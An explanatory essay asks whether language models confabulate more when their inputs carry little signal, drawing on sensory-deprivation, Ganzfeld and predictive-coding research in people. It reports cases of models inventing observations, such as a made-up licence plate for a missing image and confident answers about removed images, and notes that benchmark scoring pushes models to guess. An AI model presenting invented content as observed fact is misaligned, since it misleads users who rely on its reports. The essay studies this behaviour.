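# Why language models confabulate when their inputs carry little real signal

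## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state details they had no way of getting. For example, a user might ask for the colour of the car in a photo, forget to attach the photo, and get the answer "white". In a real test, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for the number on a licence plate without sending a picture. The model answered "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate.

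After a while in darkness or silence, some people report sights and sounds that have no outside source. This sounds similar to confabulation in language models, and it suggests that a system built to interpret its input will start producing its own content when the input contains too little information. Whether this is true of language models matters to anyone who gives them documents, search results or scans that may contain nothing useful.

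### How a model gets from an input to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The sky is", "blue" might get most of the probability, "clear" some, and all other tokens together very little. The software around the model picks one token, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such rounds. In models that accept pictures or sound, another component first converts these into numbers that the model can process alongside the words.

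The probabilities come from pretraining, a stage in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the result as an estimate of the distribution of language. They note that any such distribution also gives a distribution of continuations for every beginning it allows. Beginnings that say nothing are no exception. The probabilities have to add up to one whatever comes in, so some token always gets picked, and then another. (One special token ends the text, but it has to win the draw like any other.)

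In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models openings that named no topic, some of them only punctuation. They left out the chat formatting that normally marks an opening as a message from a user. Most of the output was coherent text, including programming problems, fiction and Bible commentary. With the formatting in place, the models often responded to an opening such as "Let's think step by step." with a short question asking what the user wanted to think through.

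Kwon and Zou attribute that difference to post-training, in which developers train the model on examples of good replies and reward it for good replies of its own. The model still works by predicting the next token, but post-training changes the probabilities. "I don't see a photo attached" and "The car is white" are both strings of tokens, and training determines which is the more likely continuation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that basic training encourages models to make things up, because they always have to guess the next word, and that the hard part is getting them to stop. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers also train models to guess, because most of the benchmarks they use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

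So an empty input will almost always yield fluent text, but that text can be a made-up answer, a question or a refusal.

### Signal, prior, confabulation, abstention

**Signal** is the information an input carries about the correct answer, and it depends little on the input's length. If the question is what colour a car is, a forty-page lease carries no signal, while the words "the New York taxi in this photo" carry a good deal even if the photo is missing, because New York taxis are usually yellow. Removing an image therefore does not always remove the signal. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the answers to many benchmark questions about images can be predicted from the wording of the question alone.

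A **prior** is what a perceiver or model expects before taking the present input into account. For the car, it is something like the model's implicit estimate of how common each colour is. Replies to vague requests partly reveal such expectations. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled fifty replies to each of eight prompts such as "Think of a food", once from a pretrained model and once from its post-trained version. The post-trained version settled on a single favourite topic far more often. Post-training can evidently narrow a model's default choices as well as teach it to hold back, and the favourite may not reflect how common things are in the world.

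**Confabulation**, or fabrication, is stating specific content as fact, or as something observed, when neither the input nor the model's knowledge supports it. Suppose a user asks what color the car in a photo is, but the photo is missing. A model that says no photo came through, then offers white as a fair guess because many cars are white, is not confabulating, because it presents its prior as a prior. A model also isn't confabulating when it answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France with an irrelevant document attached, because its existing knowledge supports the answer.

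A fabricated statement can happen to be true. If the forgotten photo did show a white car, the answer "white" was correct, even though the model had nothing to base it on. Asadi and colleagues stress that when a model describes an image nobody supplied, its answer can be right and its reasoning perfectly coherent. A test that counts only wrong answers will miss these cases.

**Abstention** is declining to answer, saying that the evidence is missing, or asking for it. Declining when the input does support an answer is an error called false abstention. A model that replies "I can't tell" to everything never confabulates, but it is useless. The training method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* ended answers based on blank images but also caused some refusals when the right image was present.

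### The dispute over the word

Most of the research literature calls these errors hallucinations. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and they see no evidence that language models have sensory experiences. They proposed "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a patient produces without recognising them as false. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes it as filling gaps in memory with no intention to deceive, most often in dementia or in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Researchers can also induce it with the "provoked confabulation" protocol in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), which consists of asking people questions they cannot answer and collecting the answers they give anyway. Asking a model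 about a photo it never received is similar.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, list two further reasons people give for preferring the word. It is kinder to people with mental illness, and healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct everyday memories. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects that "confabulation" also brings in human assumptions, since it presumes an agent with some attitude to the truth. That is a fair complaint, and the definition above tries to meet it by referring only to what a model states and what supports the statement. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred plain "fabrication". For the present question, "hallucination" has the extra drawback of implying a comparison with human perception before anyone has tested it.

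Researchers who use the word "confabulation" define it differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question. In the missing car example, a model that wrongly answers "white" every time confabulates according to Kim and colleagues but not according to Farquhar and colleagues, who exclude consistent errors. A model that answers "white", then "black", then "silver" fits the definition of Farquhar and colleagues. It may not count as confabulating under the test that Kim and colleagues use, however, because one correct colour among ten or so rephrasings, even a lucky guess, is treated as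 a sign that the model could get at the answer all along.

Both definitions also require the answer to be wrong. The broader definition used here includes guesses that happen to be right, so a confabulation rate from either paper would leave those out.

### Bayes' rule and the missing car

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

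posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the belief after the evidence has come in. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be in the two cases. For the car:

P(white | input) / P(not white | input) = [P(white) / P(not white)] × [P(input | white) / P(input | not white)]

If we assume a prior probability of 0.35 that the car is white, the prior odds are 0.35 / 0.65, or 7 to 13. Then a grainy night-time photo arrives, showing a pale shape that is twice as likely to appear if the car is white than if it is another color. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds are 14 to 13, and the probability of white rises to about 0.52. With a sharp daylight photo, the ratio might be 50, which would raise the probability to about 0.96.

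Without a photo, the input is the same question whatever the car's colour. That question is equally likely under every colour, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior odds are still 7 to 13, and the posterior equals the prior, 0.35. We can therefore define an input as carrying no signal about the colour if it doesn't change the probability of any colour.

If 35% of the cars in forgotten photos are white, 25% black, 20% grey and 20% blue, a model that always answers "white" will be wrong 65% of the time. No other guessing strategy does better, because white is the most common colour. A model that draws a colour at random from a prior with these same probabilities will match the real car only 26.5% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). Two models with identical expectations can therefore differ in how often they are wrong and in how much their answers vary, because one always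 gives its top choice and the other samples.

Bayes' rule determines what the model should believe, and 0.35 is a reasonable probability that a car it hasn't seen is white. Whether to answer "white" is a separate decision that depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention scores zero. Guessing "white" then scores 0.35 − 0.65c on average, which is positive only when c is below about 0.54. On the kind of benchmark Kalai and colleagues criticise, c is zero and the model should always guess. If c is 1, guessing loses an average of 0.30 points per question and the model should ask for the photo. An insurer recording the details of an accident would presumably set c well above 1.

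### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that language models fabricate more as the signal in their input shrinks, because they fall back on their priors and present the result as fact or as something they observed. Falling back on the prior when evidence is weak is correct under Bayes' rule. The open question is whether a model with only its prior to go on will state the result as fact or say that the evidence is missing.

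Models might instead decline to answer when the signal is gone, and there is evidence for this. Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, that is active by default and leads the model to say it has insufficient information. Recognising a familiar name suppresses the circuit and lets the model answer. If other models work like this, an input with nothing recognisable in it should be fairly unlikely to cause confabulation. An input that looks familiar but doesn't contain the answer would be riskier.

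Training also seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that it had removed every image from the prompts of CharXiv, a test that asks questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models were missing the same evidence, so a lack of signal alone cannot explain the difference. GPT-5 still fabricated some answers, though, and a missing image may be easier to detect than one that is present but uninformative.

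As the signal in its input weakens, a language model might fabricate more often, or it might abstain more often and rarely fabricate. To find out which happens, an experimenter has to lower the signal in steps, keep the question and format the same, and count fabrications and abstentions separately. Fabrication could also peak at an intermediate level of signal, where the input still looks like evidence but no longer determines the answer. An experiment that compared only full inputs with empty ones would miss that peak.

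## What people perceive when their senses get little input

Most of the human evidence goes back to psychologists at McGill University in Montreal. According to Scientific American, one of them, Donald Hebb, obtained a grant from Canada's Defense Research Board in 1951 to study how prolonged exposure to a monotonous environment affects people. His colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954.

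### The McGill experiments

In *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, Doane (1955) extended their study using essentially the same method. Thirteen male students agreed in advance to stay for three to six days at twenty dollars a day. Each lay on a bed in a small cubicle lined with white cloth, under a sixty-watt lamp that burned day and night. He wore a translucent plastic mask that let in light but no shapes, cotton gloves, and stiff cardboard cuffs that ran from his elbows to beyond his fingertips. Fans and an air conditioner hummed the whole time. He took off the gloves and cuffs for meals and trips to the toilet but kept the mask on.

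Nine of the thirteen participants reported seeing things that were not there. The simplest were patches of light, streaks and thin lines. Then came patterns like floral wallpaper, then objects such as animals, ships or printed words, and finally whole scenes. Participants typically said the images appeared in front of their eyes and did not feel like imagination. None of them had experienced anything like this while fully awake.

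The Time magazine report *Twilight of the Brain* lists some of the more elaborate visions from Heron's work. They include squirrels marching across snow with sacks on their backs, and gigantic false teeth floating down a river on a raft. One student felt pellets from a small rocket ship hit his arm. Some students gave up after a day. The visions stopped as soon as the students left the cubicle.

Nine out of thirteen is a large share, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 90%. Doane had also turned away volunteers who doubted that they could stand the conditions. He told each participant, on entering the cubicle, to report any change in what he saw, particularly any "visual images".

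Doane grouped the results with older medical observations, in which presumably nobody had asked the patients to look out for anything. In one list of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93% of patients still felt the missing limb, and some could even feel a ring on a finger they no longer had. Doane argued that damaged nerve endings might well cause pain or tingling, but that the feeling of a ring has to come from past experience. In a small set of childhood amputations, nobody who lost a limb before the age of six developed a phantom limb. Surgeons had also known since the nineteenth century that some patients became delirious, and often saw things, after an operation that left their eyes bandaged. But many of those patients were old and all were recovering from surgery, so the bandages may not have been the only cause.

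### The panic button

Orne (1969) points out in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* that the dramatic effects in early sensory deprivation studies typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through, whether the experiment lasted three weeks, three days or eight hours. If a lack of stimulation caused the effects, they should have taken roughly the same time to appear in every study. People who know how long a session will last, and who expect something to happen before it ends, could easily produce this pattern.

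Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to find. He interviewed people who had taken part in deprivation studies and found that they had known what was expected of them. He and his colleagues also asked people to guess how they would react to sensory deprivation, without putting them through it. The guesses were very similar to the published results.

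In 1964 Orne and Karl Scheibe gave participants the cues of a sensory deprivation experiment without the deprivation. According to *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966), they screened ten participants for physical and emotional disorders, had them sign a release form, and assured them repeatedly that the experiment was safe. A tray of syringes and emergency drugs stood ready. The experimenters asked the participants to report over a microphone anything strange that they saw, heard or smelled, and showed them a red "panic button" that would get them out at once. They then locked the participants for four hours in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and some optional arithmetic.

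A control group also spent four hours in the same conditions, but with no screening, release form or panic button. The experimenters told them that they were controls for a deprivation study. Afterwards the two groups differed significantly (at the .01 level) on tests like those earlier researchers had used to measure the effects of deprivation, and the differences resembled the earlier results.

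So the trappings of a deprivation study can produce many of its results, though Orne added that this does not rule out real effects of deprivation. His outcome measures were mostly tests, so the experiment is better evidence about the impairments that earlier researchers had reported than about the hallucinations.

The panic-button finding also failed to replicate. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, followed the same procedure with ten participants and ten controls, and found no significant difference on any measure. With groups this small, either result could be due to chance. But by 1991 many people had also come to see restricted stimulation as good for them, and the participants said so when asked. A panic button may only affect people who already believe that isolation is dangerous. That would fit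 Orne's theory that cues have to agree with what participants already know.

Nobody has shown that suggestion explains the McGill result, but we don't know how many of Doane's nine would have reported anything if he had not asked for images. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and Smith kept healthy people in a dark, quiet cubicle for four days. The colonel who introduced their report for the US Army wrote that the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides isolation.

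### Darkness and fog

The phrase "sensory deprivation" is a little misleading for the McGill work, because most of the students, including eleven of Doane's thirteen, had light in their eyes throughout but no patterns to see. *Sensory Deprivation*, an early review in the American Journal of Psychiatry, already distinguished reducing the intensity of stimuli from reducing their patterning, and it listed hallucinations as something that happens only in extreme cases. Researchers now often reserve "sensory deprivation" for removing the input, as with a blindfold, and use "perceptual deprivation" for input that is strong but has no structure.

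For a language model, the nearest equivalents are a missing document and a long one that is beside the point.

#### Removed input

Experiments with darkness and silence vary a lot in length, and the one described in Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) lasted a quarter of an hour. Participants reported hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood more often after deprivation than after a break in normal surroundings. The distortions were much stronger in people who tended to hallucinate in everyday life. However, the researchers had given everyone a panic button, which Orne and Scheibe had warned about 45 years earlier.

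In a longer study, Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded thirteen healthy volunteers for 96 hours. Ten of them saw things, from spots of light to faces and landscapes, generally after the first day. They knew that what they saw was not real. About the same share of participants saw things in Doane's study, although they mostly had light, unlike the blindfolded volunteers.

People who shut out stimulation for their own reasons report similar things. In *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences*, Lindahl, Kaplan and colleagues (2014) interviewed 28 Buddhist meditators using open questions such as "What was your experience with meditation?" Nine of them mentioned lights without being prompted, which is an advantage over the laboratory studies. The lights included coloured globes and a glow that filled a dark room. However, the study only admitted people who had had a significant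 or unexpected experience, and Buddhist texts have described such lights for centuries.

#### Unstructured input

A Ganzfeld (German for "whole field") is a uniform visual field. The usual way to make one is to tape half a ping-pong ball over each open eye, shine a light on them and play steady noise through headphones. Ganzflicker is a uniform field that flashes. The two differ greatly in how strongly they stimulate the eye, but neither shows any object.

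Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency*, exposed thirty people aged 18 to 50 to a Ganzflicker and a Ganzfeld. Half had the Ganzflicker first. The Ganzflicker, a screen that alternated between red and black at 10 hertz, lasted 15 minutes, and the Ganzfeld lasted 25. Participants pressed one key when a hallucination began and another when it had faded, then described in a few words what they had seen. After each session they drew their hallucinations. The researchers used the descriptions and drawings to class each hallucination as simple (colours, shapes and patterns) or complex (anything with a meaning, such as a dog or a face), and counted answers like "unsure" as simple.

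| | Ganzflicker | Ganzfeld |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hallucinations for each complex one | 11.5 | 4 |
| Most common time of onset, simple | 94 seconds | 269 seconds |
| Most common time of onset, complex | 266 seconds | 828 seconds |
| Frequent words, simple | lines, circles, spinning, tunnel | shapes, lines, pulsating, swirls |
| Frequent words, complex | dog, eyes, galaxy | flower, car, clouds |

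Simple hallucinations were 5.75 times as frequent per minute in the flicker as in the Ganzfeld. Complex ones were an estimated 1.6 times as frequent in the flicker, but the difference was not statistically significant, and thirty people are too few to tell whether it is real. (The paper prints this ratio as 0.61, which its other figures show is the Ganzfeld rate divided by the flicker rate.) Individual hallucinations lasted longer in the Ganzfeld.

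Shenyan and colleagues attribute the simple shapes to activity in the brain's early visual areas, which flicker stimulates strongly. They think complex hallucinations depend more on "top-down" processes, meaning the influence of expectation and memory on perception, and may have more in common with mental imagery.

The stronger stimulus produced far more hallucinations overall, and there was no sign that it produced fewer meaningful ones. These results don't fit the idea that people simply invent more when they get less stimulation. If something in the input triggers the meaningful hallucinations, it is probably the lack of anything recognisable, which both conditions share, rather than the lack of light.

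People who hallucinated often in one condition tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.55). They may have been more prone to hallucinate in general, or just readier to press the key. The researchers checked with two questionnaires. One gave the same correlation, while the other gave 0.28, which was not significant.

Uniform input can also make people see less. In *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness*, Pistolas, Quétard and colleagues (2025) gave participants a dial to turn up for hallucinations and down for "decays", in which the colour fades from the field or everything goes dark. People moved their eyes less during decays. Vision researchers have known about decays since the 1930s, though popular accounts of the Ganzfeld tend to mention only the hallucinations.

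#### The brain in a Ganzfeld

Schmidt, Jagannathan and colleagues (2020), in *The multimodal Ganzfeld-induced altered state of consciousness induces decreased thalamo-cortical coupling*, scanned nineteen people during 25 minutes of Ganzfeld, and for seven minutes of ordinary rest before and after. They studied the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses to the cortex. They measured coupling as the correlation between its activity and that of the cortical areas that first receive sights and sounds.

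Coupling with the visual area fell significantly compared with rest (p = 0.016). The drop for the hearing area was just short of significance (p = 0.051). Both couplings kept weakening through the session, although the light and noise stayed the same. Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as the senses having less influence and activity the brain generates itself having relatively more.

This weaker coupling is what one would expect if perception falls back on the prior when evidence runs out, but it is far from demonstrating that. The study compared Ganzfeld with rest, not moments with and without a hallucination. LSD and psilocybin also cause hallucinations, but they increase the coupling, so weaker coupling can't be a general requirement for hallucinations.

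The participants didn't report much imagery either. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 17.9 for simple imagery and 16.9 for complex imagery, with standard deviations of about 26. (The paper labels these standard errors, but with nineteen people that would imply a spread too wide for the scale.) These figures suggest that a few people saw a lot and most saw little.

### Songs and letters in noise

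Other experiments rely mainly on suggestion. Barber and Calverley (1964) asked 78 secretarial students to close their eyes and hear a record of "White Christmas", but played nothing. About half of the students said afterwards that they had heard it clearly, and 5% said they believed it had really been playing. The test took less than a minute and involved no sensory deprivation.

Later versions of the experiment added noise. Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001) had 44 undergraduates listen to white noise, a steady hiss, and press a button whenever they believed they heard Bing Crosby singing "White Christmas". Fourteen of them (32%) pressed it at least once, although the noise contained no music. They scored higher than the others on a questionnaire about proneness to fantasy, but not on one about sensitivity to social pressure. The researchers suspected, however, that some people are more willing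 to endorse odd statements, and that the button presses didn't show what anybody had heard.

The same doubt applies to vision. Liu and colleagues (2014) showed people images of pure noise after leading them to believe that half contained a face or, in another part of the experiment, a letter. People reported faces 34% of the time and letters 38% of the time. In terms of Bayes' rule, the instructions set a prior of 0.5, and the noise gave people little reason to change it. Someone who trusted the instructions could reasonably say yes now and then without seeing anything definite. A participant who must answer yes or no also can't abstain.

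Gosselin and Schyns (2003) found a way to tell whether such answers are just guesses. They told three observers that half of a long series of noise images contained a hidden letter S, and had each observer judge 20,000 images. No image contained an S. Gosselin and Schyns then averaged the images that got a "yes" and subtracted the average of those that got a "no".

To see why this is informative, suppose that an observer carries an internal template of an S, *w*, and compares each noise image *n* with it by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The observer says yes if the total passes some threshold θ:

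yes if w · n > θ

A pixel that is dark in the template will then be dark slightly more often in the "yes" images than in the "no" images. A pixel that plays no part in the template will be equally dark in both, on average. Over enough trials,

mean(n | yes) − mean(n | no) ≈ k × w

where k is a positive constant. The subtraction gives back the template. If the observer had answered at random, the difference would shrink towards zero as the trials added up and leave a grey blur. It takes thousands of trials because each pixel has so little influence on any single answer.

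After some smoothing, an S emerged. In a second experiment, people looked for a smile on a face, and the same calculation recovered a smiling mouth. Gosselin and Schyns called these "superstitious perceptions". The observers said yes when the noise happened to look a little like what they were searching for, and their own idea of an S determined what counted as a resemblance. Repeated answers to uninformative input can therefore reveal a person's prior in some detail.

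Besides giving instructions, experimenters can create expectations by training people to associate a light with a tone. Illness can also leave a person's expectations with little input to correct them, as may happen when people with failing eyesight see figures (Charles Bonnet syndrome).

### What a fair comparison has to carry over

The human figures mostly give the share of people who reported anything at all over minutes, hours or days, whereas figures for models usually give the share of answers. Comparing o3's rate of confident answers about missing images with Doane's nine out of thirteen therefore can't show that models are worse. Shenyan and colleagues counted 735 hallucinations in about twenty hours of combined exposure, or roughly one every hundred seconds, and most of those were lines, colours and shapes. A made-up licence plate is more like the complex hallucinations, which accounted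 for one in five of the total in the Ganzfeld and one in twelve or thirteen under flicker.

In almost every study, some people saw nothing while others saw a great deal, which the averages conceal. A tendency to hallucinate in daily life or to fantasise predicted part of this difference. Similarly, a result from one language model may not be typical of other models.

People's hallucinations also took time to appear. Simple shapes appeared after a minute or two in flicker and several minutes in the Ganzfeld, complex ones took longer, and blindfolded people generally needed a day. A model asked about a missing photo can make up a number plate in its first reply. If models resembled people in isolation, fabrication should build up as the uninformative input continued. Fabrication that comes at once, in response to a question that assumes there is something to see, looks more like the "White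 Christmas" result.

For that reason, experimenters should be as suspicious of a prompt's wording as Orne was of the panic button. "What is the number on the licence plate?" implies that there is a plate, just as Barber and Calverley told their students that there was a record. If an experimenter removes the picture but keeps the question, the model still gets the suggestion without the signal. Repeating the test without the picture, but with a question that assumes nothing, such as "What, if anything, can you see?", could help separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the missing signal.

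Finally, people often know that what they see or hear isn't there. Merabet's volunteers knew, and so did nearly all of the students who "heard" Bing Crosby. (Shenyan and colleagues had told their participants in advance that they would know, so their study can't settle whether people know this on their own.) Someone in a Ganzfeld who says "I can see a flower, but I know it's the ping-pong balls" has had at least a mild hallucination but has said nothing false, so they are not confabulating by the definition used for models. The 5% who thought the record was playing are a closer parallel to a model that reads out an imaginary number plate.

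## What predictive coding predicts when input is poor

A common explanation for what people see in a Ganzfeld or behind a blindfold is that perception always involves some guessing, and that the guesses shape perception more when the senses provide little information. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that the brain uses learned predictions to infer what is causing its sensory input. Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might do this. It is also the main theoretical reason to expect language models to behave like people deprived of sensory input, because language models also work by prediction.

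### Predictions go down, errors come up

Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, describe the brain as a hierarchy. Lower levels deal with simple features such as edges, and higher levels with objects and their causes. The levels exchange signals in a loop:

1. A higher level sends down a prediction of what the level below should be receiving.
2. The lower level compares the prediction with what actually arrives, and sends up the difference, called the prediction error.
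3. The higher level revises its prediction to reduce the error, and the loop starts again.

A person perceives the prediction that best accounts for the input. Suppose someone walks into a dim kitchen and mistakes a dark shape on a chair for the cat. Their brain predicts ears, but the shape has a sleeve. The error travels up and revises the prediction, and they see a jumper instead.

An error can also be mere noise, especially in the dark, so the theory gives each error a weight. The weight depends on **precision**, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal is. Mathematically, precision is one divided by the variance. If the prior and the input both have a bell-shaped spread, Bayes' rule gives

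estimate = (π_prior × m + π_input × x) / (π_prior + π_input)

where m is the average of the prior, x is what the senses report, and the two π's are the precisions. The same formula can be rearranged as

estimate = m + [π_input / (π_prior + π_input)] × (x − m)

Here x − m is the prediction error and the fraction in square brackets is its weight.

In this example, a pedestrian is judging the speed of a car on a road where speeds average 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, so the prior precision is 1/100. The car looks like it is going 80 km/h, and only the quality of the view changes.

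| View | Standard deviation of the visual report | Weight of the error | Estimate (km/h) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 5 | 0.8 | 74 | 4.5 |
| Dusk | 10 | 0.5 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Fog | 30 | 0.1 | 53 | 9.5 |
| None | unlimited | 0 | 50 | 10 |

As the precision of the input falls to zero, the estimate returns to the prior, and its uncertainty grows until it matches the prior's. A pedestrian who can't see the car should believe that it is going about 50, give or take 10, which is sensible and very different from hallucinating a car.

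So poor input produces a confident false perception only if the brain also misjudges the precision of either the prior or the input. If the pedestrian's brain gave the prior a standard deviation of 1 km/h, it would estimate about 51 km/h even in daylight, with hardly any doubt. If it mistook the foggy view for a daylight one, it would estimate 74 km/h with far more confidence than the foggy view justifies. Researchers disagree about which kind of mistake causes hallucinations.

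Some direct evidence supports the loop. Sensory areas respond less to input that confirms a prediction and more to input that violates it. But Sterzer and colleagues note that the brain could carry out Bayesian inference in other ways, so evidence that people weigh expectations against input does not establish predictive coding.

### A network that lost its input

In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see patterns, faces, animals or whole scenes, and usually know that these are not real. Vin, Galbraith and colleagues (2026), in *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*, put its prevalence at 10% to 38% of people with vision loss. The visions can start within hours or days of a sudden loss, but often take more than a year to appear when sight fades gradually.

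*Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) describes a computer model of the condition. The model is a deep Boltzmann machine, a layered network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the units they are connected to. Such a network learns by adjusting its connections until it can generate images like those in its training set. Reichert and colleagues trained one network on 60,000 pictures of squares and triangles and another on 60,000 handwritten digits.

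They then added something that real neurons do. When a neuron's input drops, it becomes more excitable over hours or days, which brings its average activity back to normal. In the model, each unit followed a simple rule:

change in excitability = rate × (normal activity − current activity)

The connections between units stayed as they were.

Making the network's units more excitable is useful in moderation. When the researchers blacked out 65% of the pixels in each picture, the network's ability to recognise shapes and digits dropped sharply, but this ability recovered almost completely as the units grew more excitable.

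Next, the researchers replaced the pictures with blanks. To find out what the network was representing, they ran the activity of its inner layers back down into an image. At first the result was blank too. Excitability rose with no visible effect, and then images resembling the shapes or digits the network had trained on appeared quite suddenly. The initial blank period is consistent with the delay in patients who lose their sight abruptly.

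The network could generate images from the start, but it produced none when its input vanished. It began to hallucinate only after its excitability had risen.

Reichert and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise, turning a random 10% of the pixels white. Hallucinations began after fewer rounds and with less adaptation than with blank input. The researchers suggest that this could explain why hallucinations tend to stop in patients who go completely blind. If neurons can only become so excitable, they may need some remaining input to set them off, even if only noise. Another possible explanation they mention is that the brain reorganises itself in the long run.

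Even a clear picture led to hallucinations if it never changed. With a single image as input, the units that represented it became less excitable and the unused units became more excitable, until the network represented objects that were not in the picture. Modestly increasing the influence of the input brought the true image back. When the researchers blanked only the top half of the pictures, the network hallucinated shapes in that half, mostly ones small enough to fit there.

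These results show that rising excitability can produce something like the syndrome, but not that it does so in patients. Reichert and colleagues set out to reproduce features that doctors had already described, which is easier than predicting new ones. However, a small trial offers some support. Vin and colleagues report that a weak current intended to calm the visual cortex made hallucinations less frequent in sixteen people with the syndrome.

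Vin and colleagues also describe two findings that fit the difference between noise and blank input. Patients' hallucinations tend to ease when they close their eyes, perhaps because the brain can then be certain there is no signal. And in some studies, most people who received cochlear implants after gradually going deaf did not hear phantom music until the implant had restored some noisy input. Vin and colleagues conclude that a low signal-to-noise ratio matters more than a loss of signal. Still, most of Merabet's blindfolded volunteers hallucinated, so knowing there is nothing to see doesn't protect people indefinitely.

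### Tones that nobody played

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome acquired their expectations over a lifetime of seeing, but an experimenter can create an expectation in a single session. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the best-known recent example, a task by Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017). Participants saw a checkerboard paired with a tone close to the limit of their hearing. On each trial they pressed a button to say whether they had heard the tone, and held it down longer if they were more confident. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the checkerboard appeared more and more often without the tone.

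All participants confidently reported hearing some tones that nobody had played. People with a history of clinically significant hallucinations reported them much more often. Using a mathematical model of perception fitted to the answers, Powers and colleagues attributed the difference to a heavier reliance on prior beliefs.

Psychologists were producing such "conditioned hallucinations" well before Powers, with very uneven success. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that some early researchers got none, while a later team induced at least one in up to 95% of participants. Motivation may be part of the reason. One experimenter told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen accurately, and got more conditioned hallucinations than a colleague who used a similar method without the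 threat. Fry and colleagues point out that the threat might have changed what people saw or just what they were prepared to report.

Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, separate perception from reporting in a mathematical model. Their example is someone in a noisy subway station who wonders whether a friend has just called their name. In the model, the person concludes that the friend did call if

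log-odds(name was called) + log-odds(saying yes pays off) ≥ 0

Suppose that, after weighing expectation and sound, the person thinks there is a 30% chance that the friend called, which gives log-odds of −0.85. If saying yes has an 80% chance of being rewarded, that adds 1.39. The total is 0.54, so the person says yes despite believing that the friend probably didn't call. A language model that has learned to guess because guessing scores points would be in a similar position. To rule this out in people, Buck and colleagues recommend looking at false reports made with high confidence, as Powers did.

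### Strong priors or weak ones?

The conditioning experiments suggest that hallucinations come from priors that are too strong. But in what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical predictive coding account, psychosis comes from priors that are too weak, or sensory signals that carry too much weight. Evidence supports this account too. People with psychosis are less susceptible to some visual illusions that depend on expectations, and they fail to dampen the sensations their own actions cause. If the brain doesn't predict a person's inner speech properly, the speech may surprise them and sound like someone else's voice.

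Patients with schizophrenia who hallucinate more also rely more on expectations when they judge uncertain sounds, and amphetamine can cause the same bias. According to *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026), these expectations don't have to come from the experiment. Some studies suggest that hallucination-prone people generally expect to hear speech in noise.

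Sterzer and colleagues think both accounts could be right about different parts of the process. A strong prior for speech might turn noise in the auditory system into words, while a weak prediction of one's own inner speech might make the words seem to come from someone else.

The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, so making the prior four times as precise shifts it exactly as much as making the input a quarter as precise. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) makes a similar point about voices. Someone may hear a voice because they expect one too firmly, or because they give too little weight to the silence that contradicts it. A stronger prior leaves less uncertainty than a weaker input does, but an experiment that records only yes or no answers misses that difference and can't distinguish the two cases.

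Researchers have also tended to study different theories with different tasks. Buck and colleagues complain that this is true of the strong-prior theory and a prominent rival, which says the brain attaches too much importance to random events. They want a single experiment for which the two theories make different predictions.

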